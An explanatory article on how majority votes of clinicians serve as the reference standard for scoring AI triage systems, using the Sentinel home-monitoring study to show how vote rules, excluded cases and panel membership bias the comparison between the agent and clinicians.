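# Majority vote of clinicians as the reference standard for AI triage, and the bias when the AI is one of the raters

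## Why AI triage is scored against clinicians' judgement

Triage is the sorting of patients by how urgently they need care. Emergency departments triage patients on arrival, telephone services by asking questions, and hospital clinics when a referral letter arrives. Someone with little time and incomplete information assigns each patient an urgency category, called the triage level, which determines who waits and for how long. AI systems now assign these levels too, using triage notes, letters and readings that patients send in from home. Researchers need a right answer for every case to judge how well an AI system does this, but few triage decisions ever produce one. Researchers therefore often ask several clinicians and treat the level that most of them chose as correct.

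### Levels, and two ways to get them wrong

Emergency departments mostly use published scales. Two of the best known, the Emergency Severity Index and the Korean Triage and Acuity Scale, have five levels, from 1 for a patient who needs immediate intervention to 5 for one whose problem is not urgent. A nurse commonly sets the level on arrival, though in some hospitals a doctor does. Symptom checkers are apps and websites that people use at home to help decide whether to seek care. Kopka and Feufel (2026), in *How to Evaluate the Accuracy of Symptom Checkers*, recommend a coarser scheme for studies of these tools, with levels for emergency, non-emergency and self-care.

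*From Days to Minutes* (Kim, Kung and colleagues, 2026) tested Sentinel, an AI agent that the company AnsibleHealth built to triage home readings of blood pressure, oxygen and weight from patients with chronic illness. The agent runs on a large language model, retrieves the patient's records through software tools and assigns one of four levels. "Emergency" means clinical staff should contact the patient within 60 minutes, and "urgent" means within 24 hours. "Monitor" calls for a review within 14 days, and "not an issue" requires no action. AnsibleHealth also paid for the study, and six of the study's authors supplied the human ratings.

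The reference standard is the answer that researchers treat as correct. Under-triage means rating a case as less urgent than the reference standard does, and over-triage means rating it as more urgent. Under-triage delays treatment for someone who may be seriously ill, and the harm can be permanent. Over-triage uses staff time and beds on people who could have waited. Ashour, Sami and colleagues (2026), in *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning*, a review of 27 studies, point out that it worsens crowding and so harms other patients. In home monitoring, it can also lead clinicians to ignore alarms because they receive too many. When Kim and colleagues ran a simple rule with fixed cut-offs on 500 readings, it marked 55.8% of them urgent. Triage in practice leans towards caution. Wong and Wong (2026), in *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation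 for Emergency Triage*, cite a US estimate that 28.9% of emergency visits were over-triaged and 3.3% under-triaged.

One reading from the Sentinel study shows how widely careful clinicians can disagree. An 82-year-old woman with heart failure, kidney disease and severe lung disease had a blood pressure of 172/117 and a pulse of 59. A clinician might reasonably choose "monitor" because this was a single home measurement, home cuffs are fallible, and her care team already knew her blood pressure was a concern. Another might choose "emergency" because her diastolic pressure was far above its usual level of about 79 and her pulse had dropped from 111 at the previous reading. Most of her three raters chose "monitor". The agent chose "emergency", as did two physicians who reviewed the case later, though they could see the agent's reasoning. Scored against the majority vote, the agent's answer counts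 as over-triage by two levels.

### What the scores mean

The usual scores come from medical testing, where a result is either positive or negative, so Kim and colleagues reduced their four levels to two, counting "emergency" and "urgent" as actionable and the others as not. Three clinicians rated each of the 500 readings. For 467 readings, at least two chose the same level, and that level became the reference standard for scoring the agent.

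| | Vote: actionable | Vote: not actionable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent: actionable | 92 | 52 | 144 |
| Agent: not actionable | 12 | 311 | 323 |
| Total | 104 | 363 | 467 |

Sensitivity is the share of cases positive by the reference standard that the test also flags, here 92 of 104, or 88.5%. Specificity is the share of cases negative by the standard that the test does not flag, here 311 of 363, or 85.7%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that are positive by the standard, here 92 of 144, or 63.9%. By the panel's judgement, roughly one alert in three was unnecessary.

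A triage tool can reach high sensitivity by flagging many cases that aren't urgent. The fixed cut-offs caught 102 of the 104 actionable readings, more than the agent did, but their specificity was 59.2%. In a more extreme example from *Symptom checkers* (Donner-Banzhoff, Schaefer and colleagues, 2026), a symptom checker that recommends professional care in 85% of episodes, and catches 90% of the one in five that warrant it, has a specificity of only 16%. Positive predictive value also depends heavily on how common urgent cases are. Among the 467 readings, 22% were actionable. If only 5% had been, the same sensitivity and specificity would have given a positive predictive value of about 25%, meaning that about three in four alerts would have been false.

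Reducing four levels to two hides some mistakes, such as calling an emergency merely urgent. The agent chose the same level as the vote on 324 of the 467 readings (69.4%), a higher level on 105, and a lower level on 38.

Some agreement happens by luck. Suppose two raters each call 10 patients in 100 urgent, picking at random. They will still agree on about 82 patients: one whom both call urgent and 81 whom neither does. Kappa is a measure that removes this head start:

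κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two raters agree on 90 patients, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44, which looks much less impressive than 90%. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

For Sentinel's four levels, the published totals imply a chance agreement of 34.5% and a plain kappa of 0.53. Kim and colleagues report 0.778 because they used quadratic weights, which penalise a disagreement by the square of its distance, so a miss by three levels counts nine times as much as a miss by one. This weighting raises the agent's score because 95.9% of its answers fell within one level of the vote. But weighted kappa penalises calling an emergency "monitor" exactly as much as calling a "monitor" case an emergency, and few clinicians would consider those errors equally serious.

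Exact agreement can also be fairly high while kappa is modest. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* compared seven language models with the levels that emergency physicians had assigned to 39,375 patients at a Greek university hospital. The best models matched the physicians' level in 61.7% of cases, but their weighted kappa was only about 0.467. This can happen when most patients fall into one or two levels, because guessing the most common level then often gives a match.

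All of these formulas assume that the reference standard is correct. Kim and colleagues also scored the agent on all 500 readings against the highest level that any of the three clinicians had chosen. Sensitivity fell from 88.5% to 80.0%, and specificity rose from 85.7% to 92.0%. The agent's answers were the same, and the scores changed because the researchers had redefined a right answer and added back 33 readings on which the three clinicians had each chosen a different level.

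### Why urgency has no biopsy

If an AI system classifies a mole as cancerous from a photograph, a pathologist can check by examining the tissue. Pathologists make mistakes, and tissue tests have known limits for some diseases. For example, *The problem with the 'truth'* argues that the traditional standard for endometriosis, surgery with or without microscopy, needs rethinking before anyone trains AI on it. Even so, the test is meant to establish a fact about the patient's body that does not depend on who examines it.

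A triage level is a judgement about what somebody should do. "Contact this patient within 60 minutes" depends on facts, a forecast, and a view of how much risk is tolerable and what else the staff could do with the hour. Two clinicians could agree that a woman with a blood pressure of 172/117 has, say, a one in 200 chance of a stroke before tomorrow, and still disagree about whether anyone should phone her tonight, which more data about her health would not resolve.

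AI triage is sometimes scored against clinicians' judgement even when a biopsy could confirm the disease. *Mobile AI-Assisted Oral Lesion Triage for Community Oral Cancer Screening* describes a field trial in which three specialists set the standard by reviewing photographs of each participant's mouth. The researchers said this standard reflected decisions in community screening rather than a tissue diagnosis. The specialists could see the AI's classification while they reviewed the photographs.

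Kim and colleagues considered scoring triage against patient outcomes but judged it impracticable for isolated home readings examined in retrospect. The larger problem is probably that triage exists to change outcomes, so an effective response can make the right decision look mistaken. Suppose a nurse rings the woman within the hour, a doctor adjusts her drugs and she has no stroke. Her record then shows an uneventful week, and a researcher who defines urgency by outcomes would mark "emergency" as over-triage.

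The Sentinel study had this difficulty because AnsibleHealth's clinical team received a reading for evaluation and follow-up as soon as any reviewing clinician rated it urgent or emergency. That was a sensible safeguard, but the ratings would have influenced what later happened to those patients. Outcomes also depend on chance. Some patients deteriorate from a cause that nobody could have seen at triage, and some alarming readings lead to no harm even without treatment.

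Many outcomes, most clearly hospital admission, are themselves clinicians' decisions. In *Machine learning to predict hospital admission at triage in paediatric emergency care*, Pérez, Galindo Osorio and colleagues (2026) reviewed ten studies and criticised the reliance on clinicians' judgement as the gold standard, because admission practice varies between institutions and responds to non-clinical pressures. They report that only two of the ten used standardised, objective criteria. Death is harder to dispute, but researchers still have to choose the period in which to count deaths. The studies covered in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Triage Systems in Emergency Departments* used two, seven or thirty days.

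Donner-Banzhoff and colleagues propose a compromise for symptom checkers. Researchers would follow up every episode of illness, including those that never reached a doctor, and a panel of clinicians would then decide which action would have been appropriate. The panel would know far more than anyone knew at the time, but the standard would still be its judgement. The study would also be expensive. They calculate that it would need 62,000 episodes to include 310 of acute, life-threatening illness, assuming these make up 0.5% of the total.

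### Which standards researchers use

In *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople*, Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel (2025) reviewed 19 studies of decisions about whether and where to seek care. Going by the comparators they list, ten studies took their correct answers from two or more physicians and two from a single triage nurse. Six reused the answers of an earlier study, and the reviewers found no information for one. Physicians on a panel most often rated the cases separately and then settled their differences by discussion.

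The 2015 audit by Semigran and colleagues, which began this line of research, did not report how its correct answers were set. Kopka and Feufel report that two physicians rated its 45 written cases independently and then discussed their disagreements. Five of the six studies that borrowed their answers took them from this audit. Nearly a third of the 19 studies, including the audit itself, therefore rest on the same two doctors' judgement of one set of cases. All 19 rest on clinicians' judgement of some kind.

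Machine learning in emergency departments has mainly been used to predict events such as intensive care, hospital admission or infection. Ashour and colleagues assembled 13 studies with performance figures and list only one under agreement on urgency. There is no such count yet for referral letters. Foley, Hession and colleagues (2026) have published a protocol, *The use of artificial intelligence models for interpretation and triage*, for a review that will record each study's standard. They intend to treat "performance" only as agreement with that standard.

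AI for eye images, a field with many approved products, offers a comparison with triage. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* (Ong, Taribagil and colleagues, 2025) examined 167 datasets used to test diagnostic accuracy. Of these, 17% had one grader, 26% had two, and 25% had three or more. The publications did not specify the number of graders for the rest, about a third.

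Recent emergency studies of language models use different reference standards. The Greek hospital's standard was the level assigned by one treating physician, with a senior colleague on call for doubtful cases. In *Artificial Intelligence Models for Predicting Triage in Emergency Departments*, three senior physicians rated 657 cases without seeing the nurse's level or any AI output. They disagreed on 155 of them, nearly a quarter, and settled those by discussion followed by a vote. *Performance of ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek for non-critical triage support* used nurses' levels and had two physicians check a sample of 50, with a third to break ties. *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* used three standards: nurses' first assessments, levels that experts agreed on afterwards, and worked cases from the Emergency Severity Index handbook, which come close to a guideline standard. Wong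 and Wong scored their system against both expert consensus and severity defined by later outcomes.

Sentinel's reference standard was the majority vote of three clinicians. Its 69.4% is how often the agent agreed with that majority, and the blood-pressure case shows that this can differ from how often it was right. Testing whether the agent triages better than the clinicians on the panel requires scoring them too. But each clinician is scored against a vote that includes their own, while the agent is scored against a vote cast only by others, so the two scores may not measure the same thing.

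## How a majority vote becomes the reference standard

When clinicians disagree about a case, researchers need a rule for combining their answers, and different rules can produce different reference standards from the same ratings.

### One split case, six rules

Suppose three clinicians, Allen, Bell and Cruz, use the four levels from the Sentinel study to rate a home oxygen reading of 87% from a man with chronic lung disease. Allen chooses "monitor", Bell "urgent" and Cruz "emergency".

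Under simple majority, a level becomes the standard if more than half of the raters chose it. If no level qualifies, the researchers must drop the reading or settle it some other way. In *Performance of a Support Vector Machine Learning Tool for Diagnosing Diabetic Retinopathy*, Nissen, Nørgaard and colleagues (2023) dropped 11 of 1,001 eyes because three ophthalmologists had each given a different grade for diabetic retinopathy (damage that diabetes does to the retina). Some researchers require more than a bare majority. For *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), 50 clinicians rated 112 written cases, with five to eight ratings for each. A case had a single clear answer only if at least 75% of its raters chose the same level, and 62 cases met that threshold. With three raters, it would require all three to agree.

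The median rule orders the ratings by urgency and takes the middle one, here "urgent". With three raters, it differs from the majority rule only when all three choose different levels, because any level chosen by two raters is also the median. The median rule always produces a result, though it may be a level that only one rater chose.

Taking the highest level that anyone chose gives "emergency". This guards against missed emergencies because one worried clinician is enough to set the label, but it also lets one overcautious clinician raise the level unnecessarily. If each of three raters wrongly calls a harmless reading urgent one time in ten, independently of the others, at least one will do so for 27% of harmless readings. With five raters the figure is 41%.

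If the three discuss the case until they agree, the result depends on what they tell one another. Allen might point out that 87% is normal for this man, and the others might lower their ratings to "monitor". Or Cruz might have noticed that he left hospital two days ago. Discussion can correct an oversight, which counting votes cannot, but it also lets a confident colleague sway the others. Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues (2013), in *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research*, warn that panel members influence each other, for better or worse. In *Optimizing the use of expert panel reference diagnoses in diagnostic studies*, three experts judged 11 patients with suspected neurodegenerative disease, first alone and then together. Agreement rose from 52% to 94%, but their average confidence, initially 85%, did not rise. The physicians in *Artificial Intelligence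 Models for Predicting Triage in Emergency Departments* did not know during their discussion which ratings had differed, which may have made it easier to change their minds.

A senior arbiter who settles a split vote might choose any level. In *Real-Time Integration of an AI-Based ECG Interpretation System in the Emergency Department*, five emergency specialists voted on each heart tracing, and a cardiologist settled those without a majority. The standard for the most disputed cases then rests on one person's opinion. The cardiologist also reread a random sample of tracings that the majority had called negative, which is a useful check on the vote.

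The sixth rule weights the raters by their estimated accuracy. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each rater's error rates when nobody knows the true answers. Their method gives every rater a table of probabilities. Allen's table records how often he chooses each of the four levels when the true level is "monitor", how often when it is "urgent", and so on. For each possible true level, the method then multiplies four numbers:

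(share of all cases at that level) × (chance of Allen's rating at that level) × (chance of Bell's) × (chance of Cruz's)

The probability of each level is its product divided by the sum of all four products. Suppose Allen is usually right, while Bell and Cruz often rate too high. The calculation below uses invented figures.

| True level | Share of cases | Allen chooses "monitor" | Bell chooses "urgent" | Cruz chooses "emergency" | Probability, given all three ratings |
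|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 5% | 2% | 30% | 95% | 1.2% |
| Urgent | 20% | 10% | 80% | 40% | 26.9% |
| Monitor | 25% | 85% | 40% | 20% | 71.4% |
| Not an issue | 50% | 5% | 10% | 5% | 0.5% |

The most probable level is "monitor", the lowest that anyone chose. Depending on the rule, the same three ratings give no answer, "urgent", "emergency" or "monitor". Under two other rules, the result depends on who takes part.

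### Where the weights come from

Dawid and Skene's method estimates error rates from the ratings themselves. It starts with a rough answer for every case, such as the most common rating. It then estimates each rater's error rates as if those answers were correct, uses the error rates to revise the answers, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing. A rater who often disagrees with the others ends up with less influence, which is sensible if the rater is careless but a mistake if the rater is the only one who reads the notes properly.

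Dawid and Skene tried the method on anaesthetists' ratings of 45 patients' health before surgery. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, reanalysed those ratings with a newer version. The model assigned a grade with near certainty to 40 of the patients. For another, it gave a 60% chance of the second grade and a 40% chance of the first, where a vote would have shown only the winning grade. Pullin and colleagues also ran it on five dentists' readings of X-rays and found differences that a simple vote ignores. Four of the dentists were very accurate on healthy teeth and less so on decay, while the fifth was much better at spotting decay than at recognising healthy teeth.

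Estimating the tables takes a lot of data. With four levels, each rater's table has 16 probabilities, one for each combination of true and chosen level. The Sentinel clinicians' votes identified only 24 emergencies. Three of the six clinicians rated each one, so a clinician saw about 12 on average, which is too few to estimate well how often that clinician misses an emergency.

Weighting the raters may also change the labels little in practice. Silva-Clavería, Matas and colleagues (2024), in *Concordance in Basal Cell Carcinoma Diagnosis*, asked four dermatologists which of seven visual features appeared in each of 204 skin images. A majority vote, with the most experienced dermatologist breaking ties, gave the same labels as Dawid and Skene's method on 200 images. On average, a pair of dermatologists gave the same labels on only 128. Using several raters mattered far more than the formula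 for combining them, although both formulas could be wrong even where they agree.

Researchers don't always say which rule they used. Bertens and colleagues reviewed 81 diagnostic studies, published up to 2012, that used expert panels. In 51 the panel decided together, and in 17 the researchers combined individual judgements. Only 29 of the 81 reported how they handled disagreements. Of the 63 that gave the panel's size, 47 used two or three members. *The LEADING guideline* has since set reporting standards for such panels, on the grounds that no earlier guideline covered them fully.

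### Why a vote can beat its voters

One argument for voting is that a majority can be right more often than any of its members. Suppose three clinicians each make a two-way choice, such as whether a reading needs action, and each is right 80% of the time. Suppose also that their errors are independent, meaning that when one gets a case wrong, the others are no more likely than usual to get it wrong too. All three are right in 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51.2% of cases, and exactly two are right in 3 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 38.4%, so the majority is right in 89.6%. With five such clinicians, the majority would be right in 94.2%.

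The Marquis de Condorcet published the general result in 1785. Under the same result, voting lowers accuracy when each rater is wrong more than half the time. If each rater is right 40% of the time, the majority of three is right 35.2% of the time. Clinicians who are good overall can still be wrong more than half the time on one kind of case, such as a slow deterioration that looks harmless on any given day, and on those cases a vote is wrong more often than a single clinician.

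The gain also shrinks when errors overlap. If all three clinicians fail on exactly the same cases, the majority is right 80% of the time and the second and third opinions add nothing. Real panels probably fall somewhere between this and fully independent errors. For example, one patient summary in ten might omit a crucial fact, so that every clinician gets the case wrong. If each clinician is independently right on 88.9% of the other cases, each still scores 80% overall, but the majority scores 86.9%. Adding more clinicians who read the same summaries could not raise the majority's score above 90%.

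Researchers often describe raters as independent when they mean that the raters worked separately. Working separately prevents copying, but raters can still make the same mistake because they read the same misleading summary or picked up the same habit in training. Dawid and Skene's method multiplies the raters' probabilities together, so it needs their errors to be independent. If two raters make the same mistake for the same reason, the method counts it as two pieces of evidence, and their agreement makes both look accurate.

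### Voting and discussion in eye screening

The best-known comparison of voting with discussion comes from eye screening. Google researchers had tested their algorithm for detecting diabetic retinopathy in retinal photographs against a majority vote of ophthalmologists. Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) studied how the choice of standard mattered in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*. Three retina specialists separately graded each photograph on a five-point scale, from no retinopathy to the most advanced form. They then discussed every image they had graded differently until they agreed, a process known as adjudication.

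After discussion, the specialists judged that 210 of the 1,813 usable images showed moderate or worse disease. The majority vote of their original grades had missed 25 of these (11.9%), including 22 where the majority grade was no retinopathy, and had wrongly flagged only 10 others. Discussion therefore mostly found disease that two or more specialists had overlooked. Individually, the three specialists had found between 74% and 82% of the 210 images.

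The same three people produced the final consensus, so this part of the study can't show by itself that discussion moved them closer to the truth. They also tightened the definitions of the grades during the discussion, so some grades changed more because of a new rule than because someone looked more carefully. Still, a tiny bulge in a blood vessel is either there or not, and a colleague can point it out. Discussion will sometimes settle disputes about triage too, but probably not when clinicians disagree about how much risk is acceptable.

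Krause and colleagues also asked three general ophthalmologists to grade the same images. None had taken part in the consensus, so their grades allow a cleaner test of pooling. Individually they found 75.2%, 74.9% and 76.4% of the moderate or worse cases, and their majority vote found 83.8%. The majority would have found 84.9% if their errors had been independent, so voting reduced missed cases by nearly the expected amount.

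The majority vote did not reduce false alarms. The three ophthalmologists wrongly flagged 0.9%, 2.1% and 2.5% of the images that the specialists graded below moderate. If those errors had been independent, the majority would have flagged about 0.1%. It flagged 1.9%, slightly more than the three flagged on average. Of its 31 false alarms, 20 were images that the specialists had graded mild, so the ophthalmologists seem to have shared a lower threshold for "moderate", which a majority vote cannot correct.

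For moderate or worse disease, the Google team's progress also looked about 30% larger when they scored their models against the specialists' consensus instead of their majority vote. They used the area under the curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation of diseased from healthy eyes. The old model scored 0.952 against the majority vote and 0.942 against the consensus, and the improved model scored 0.986 against both.

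Adjudication was expensive, though, so Krause and colleagues used it only for the test images and the 3,737 images with which they tuned the model, and relied on cheaper grades for the 1.67 million training images. *Deep Learning vs. Human Graders for Classifying Severity Levels of Diabetic Retinopathy* (2018), a later study that tested an algorithm on images from Thailand's national screening programme, made a similar compromise. Pairs of retina specialists graded images up to three times, and a senior specialist settled any remaining disagreements, but to save time they did not adjudicate differences between no disease and mild disease. *Who Said What* (2017), another retinopathy project, also used a committee's consensus as its test standard, but trained its model on the separate opinions of many doctors.

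Recent studies still use majority voting, including Nissen and colleagues in 2023 and *MAPLES-DR* (2024), a set of 198 labelled retinal images. In *MAPLES-DR*, three specialists voted and met only to discuss images on which all three disagreed. There were 5 of these for retinopathy and 12 for macular oedema, a swelling at the centre of the retina. This saves the specialists time, but two-to-one votes are never discussed. In the Google study, the majority missed 25 serious cases and labelled 22 of them "no retinopathy", so a panel that discusses only three-way splits would probably have left most of them uncorrected.

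### The Sentinel panel

Kim and colleagues used a simple majority vote without discussion. They took 500 readings (228 blood-pressure, 195 oxygen and 77 weight) from one weekday in 2026. The readings came from 340 patients in 25 US states, with an average age of 70. Three physicians and three nurse practitioners each rated 250 readings without seeing one another's answers or the agent's. They could see 30 days of trends, the patient's diagnoses and hospital stays, the past year's clinical notes and summaries of recent calls. They had unlimited time, but each clinician's median time per reading was between 7 and 28 seconds.

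The agent, which had to look up its own information, took a median of 94.5 seconds. Kim and colleagues restricted it to records that existed when the patient took the reading. The clinicians and the agent had the same written guide to the four levels, whose tie-breaker favoured "emergency" when an immediate danger was possible but uncertain.

The clinicians applied this guide very differently. One called 0.8% of readings emergencies (about 2 out of 250) and another 16% (about 40). Six people can form 20 different trios, so the standard for a reading depended partly on which three clinicians rated it. Bertens and colleagues recommend that the same members judge every case where possible, but having all six rate everything would have doubled the work here.

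The six clinicians, who all co-authored the study, list AnsibleHealth as an affiliation. They could not see the agent's answers, so they could not have copied them or deliberately agreed with them. But the panel and the agent followed the same company's guide, and clinicians elsewhere might have voted differently. A panel from another organisation would have been a harder test of the agent.

The three clinicians all agreed on 214 readings and split two to one on 253. The remaining 33 were three-way splits, which Kim and colleagues left out of the main results. One of the three clinicians therefore disagreed with the standard on 54% of its 467 readings. The agent matched the standard on 69.4% of readings, though not evenly across levels.

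| Level | Readings at this level by majority vote | Of these, agent agreed | Readings the agent put at this level | Share of these that matched the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 24 | 23 (95.8%) | 56 | 41.1% |
| Urgent | 80 | 45 (56.3%) | 88 | 51.1% |
| Monitor | 121 | 53 (43.8%) | 93 | 57.0% |
| Not an issue | 242 | 203 (83.9%) | 230 | 88.3% |

The agent found 23 of the 24 emergencies, but with so few cases the 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from about 80% to 99%. It also called 33 other readings emergencies that the majority had placed lower, so fewer than half of its emergency calls matched the vote. The panel may have been wrong about some of those 33. Kim and colleagues had two physicians re-judge the agent's most extreme over-triage and added a leave-one-out comparison with the clinicians. On the two middle levels, the agent agreed with the vote only about half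 the time.

### What the excluded readings change

Dropping the 33 three-way splits made sense for the four-level comparison, since they had no majority level. It was unnecessary for the question of whether a reading needed action within a day, because three people answering yes or no always produce a majority. For example, a reading rated "not an issue", "monitor" and "emergency" has two votes against action within a day.

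The agent flagged 166 of all 500 readings as urgent or emergency, including 144 of the 467 that were kept (31%). It must therefore have flagged 22 of the 33 that Kim and colleagues excluded (67%). The published counts don't show whether most clinicians favoured action on each excluded reading, but they do limit what the agent's sensitivity and specificity could have been over all 500. If the majority had favoured action on exactly the 22 that the agent flagged, sensitivity would have been 90.5% and specificity 86.1%. If the majority had favoured action on exactly the other 11, the figures would have been 80.0% and 80.8%. The published 88.5% and 85.7% are towards the top of these ranges.

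The highest-level rule keeps all 500 readings. Kim and colleagues present the agent's scores against it, 80.0% sensitivity and 92.0% specificity, as evidence that the results are robust. Combined with the 166 alerts, those percentages imply that 175 readings counted as needing action under this rule, compared with 104 under the majority vote, and that the agent flagged 140 of the 175. The 71 added readings include all 33 three-way splits, because only two of the four levels mean no action, so three different ratings must include at least one that calls for action. On the other 38, one clinician had wanted action and the other two had not.

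The agent flagged 26 of those 38. The majority vote had counted all 26 as false alarms, which was half of the agent's 52 false alarms. The highest-level rule counted them as correct, and the share of the agent's alerts that were correct rose from 63.9% to 84.3%.

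## Clinicians scored against a vote they helped to cast

Whether 69.4% is a good score for the Sentinel agent depends on how often a clinician would match the same vote. The three clinicians who cast the vote make a poor comparison because each one's own vote is part of the standard, which raises that clinician's score. With a panel of three, this part-whole effect can be large enough to make a perfect AI score lower than a panel clinician who is wrong three times in ten.

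### Where the advantage comes from

Suppose Allen, Bell and Cruz only have to decide whether each of 1,000 readings needs action. Each is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. A fourth clinician, Dunn, is equally accurate and rates the same readings but has no vote.

Bell and Cruz agree on 680 readings. They are both right on 640 and both wrong on 40. Their answer is the majority vote on all 680, whatever Allen answers. Allen and Dunn each give the same answer as them on 520 of the 680 (80% of the 640 and 20% of the 40).

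On the other 320 readings, Bell and Cruz disagree, so Allen's vote decides the majority and he always agrees with it. Dunn agrees with the majority only when he gives the same answer as Allen, which two such clinicians do 68% of the time, or on about 218 of the 320 readings. In total, Allen agrees with the majority on 840 of the 1,000 readings (84.0%) and Dunn on about 738 (73.8%). The difference between these rates is the part-whole effect, and it comes entirely from the readings where Bell and Cruz disagree.

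The general formula is short. Let p be the chance that each panel member is right. Allen disagrees with the majority only when Bell and Cruz agree with each other against him. Either he is right and they are both wrong, or he is wrong and they are both right:

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

He therefore agrees with the majority with probability 1 − p(1 − p). For an outside rater who is right with probability q, the chance of agreeing with a majority that is right with probability M is:

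qM + (1 − q)(1 − M)

When p is 0.8, M is 0.896, and an outside AI would need to be right about 92.9% of the time to match Allen's score of 84.0%. That AI would make about 7 mistakes in 100 cases and get the same score as a clinician who made 20.

Even an AI that never made a mistake would score only 89.6%, because it would lose a mark whenever the majority was wrong. If the clinicians are less accurate, its score can fall below theirs. When each clinician is right 70% of the time, each agrees with the panel's majority on 79.0% of cases, and the perfect AI agrees with it on 78.4%. The two scores are equal when the clinicians' accuracy is about 70.7%, and below that a study of this kind would tend to rank error-prone clinicians above an AI that was always right. In the extreme case, three people tossing coins would each agree with their own majority 75% of the time, and a fourth coin-tosser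 would agree with it 50% of the time.

### What a larger panel changes

The table keeps every clinician's accuracy at 80%, with independent errors and a two-way choice.

| Panel size | Majority is right | Panel member agrees with majority | Equally good outside rater agrees | Gap (points) | Accuracy an outside AI needs to look equal to a member |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 89.6% | 84.0% | 73.8% | 10.2 | 92.9% |
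| 5 | 94.2% | 81.4% | 76.5% | 4.9 | 85.6% |
| 7 | 96.7% | 80.6% | 78.0% | 2.6 | 82.8% |

The gap shrinks because a member's vote decides the majority only when the other members are evenly split. This happens on 32% of cases with two other members, 15.4% with four and 8.2% with six. On those cases the member always agrees with the majority, while the outside rater agrees 68% of the time. A larger panel is also right more often, so the member's score falls and the outside rater's score rises towards the clinicians' true accuracy of 80%.

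Clinicians who make the same mistakes disagree less often, which reduces the advantage a panel member gains from having voted. Suppose, as in the previous section, that one patient summary in ten misleads everybody and each clinician is right on 88.9% of the rest. A member of a panel of three would then score 91.1% against the panel's vote, and an equally accurate outside rater who read the same summaries would score 87.6%. This advantage depends mostly on how often panel members disagree, and in triage they disagree often.

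### The clinicians' score in the Sentinel study

Kim and colleagues do not report how often their clinicians matched the majority vote, but the rate can be calculated from their published counts. All three clinicians matched it on the 214 unanimous readings (642 ratings), and two of the three matched it on the 253 readings that split two to one (506 ratings). In total, 1,148 of 1,401 clinician ratings, or 81.9%, agreed with the majority. The agent agreed on 324 of 467 readings, or 69.4%. Taken at face value, these figures put the agent 12.6 percentage points below the average clinician.

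A reading has a majority level only if at least two of its three clinicians chose that level, so the clinicians' combined score could not fall below 66.7%. That holds even if one of the three had disagreed on every reading, whereas the agent could have scored zero. Leaving out the 33 readings that got three different levels also raised the clinicians' score, since any single level could have matched at most one of the three ratings. The median rule keeps those readings and would give the clinicians a score of 78.7%.

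On its own, 81.9% is weak evidence. Suppose three raters picked one of the four levels at random for every reading, and the researchers dropped the three-way splits. Each rater would agree with the majority on 70% of the remaining readings, slightly more often than the agent agreed with clinicians who had read the patients' notes. A fourth person who picked at random but had no vote would agree with the majority 25% of the time.

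Kim and colleagues call this problem a "structural asymmetry". They point out that a clinician who habitually under-triages can still score well if the other two happen to agree. Their remedy is a leave-one-out comparison, which scores each clinician against only the other two.

### Whether the panel members deserve their higher scores

Someone could argue that the scores need no correction. Triage has no independent test, like a biopsy, to confirm the right level, so perhaps the correct level is whatever the panel's majority chose. A clinician who voted with the majority would then be right by definition, the 81.9% would be a fair score, and the agent would have given more wrong answers.

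Sitting on the panel raises a clinician's score without making the clinician any better at triage, so the score is a poor measure of who triages well. Allen and Dunn are equally good, but their scores differ by ten points. Each Sentinel clinician sat on the panel for half of the 500 readings. If one of them had rated all 500 with the same care, we should expect a higher score on the half where that clinician had a vote.

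Different panels can also give different answers. Duggan, Reicher and colleagues (2021), in *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*, asked six radiologists to read 1,100 chest X-rays for six findings, first alone and then in two panels of three. Majority votes were more reproducible than individual readings for all six findings, and discussion improved reproducibility further for some. The study thus treats each panel's answer as an estimate that another panel might not repeat. In its 2022 guidance on studies of computer-aided detection in radiology, the US Food and Drug Administration similarly recommends confidence intervals that allow, where appropriate, for variability in the "truth" as well as in the readers and the cases.

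A study's conclusion can depend on who sets the reference standard. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026), AI help seemed to benefit non-experts labelling medical images. When the researchers scored the same answers against a consensus of independent radiologists, the benefit was small and no longer statistically significant.

The objection holds for a narrower question. Suppose AnsibleHealth triaged by a vote of three and wanted to know how many decisions would change if one member decided alone. On these 467 readings, 18.1% of decisions would change, or 30.6% if the agent decided alone. Those figures are fair descriptions of this panel. *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement* (2026) recommends that studies state whether their conclusions concern the readers who took part or future readers. The claim that clinicians triage better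 than the agent concerns future readers, and the 81.9% does not support it.

*When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026), which concerns AI systems that grade clinical text, reserves terms such as sensitivity for cases where researchers set the standard in advance and independently of the rater. Otherwise it recommends reporting percent agreement. That recommendation would apply to clinicians on the panel, because their own votes help set the standard.

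### How the eye studies scored their graders

The Google team's first study of diabetic retinopathy, *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm* (Gulshan, Peng and colleagues, 2016), compared an algorithm with the same ophthalmologists whose votes set the reference standard. It tested the algorithm on two sets of retinal photographs, one graded by eight ophthalmologists and the other by seven. A photograph counted as needing referral if at least half of its graders thought so. The main figure plots the algorithm's performance alongside a point for each ophthalmologist, and the article describes no adjustment for the votes they had cast.

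With seven or eight graders, the effect on overall agreement would have been small, and sensitivity was probably affected most. In the larger set, all eight ophthalmologists agreed on 85.6% of the photographs that the majority judged non-referable, but on only 19.6% of those it judged referable. Close votes, where one grader can change the result, must therefore have been much more common among the referable cases.

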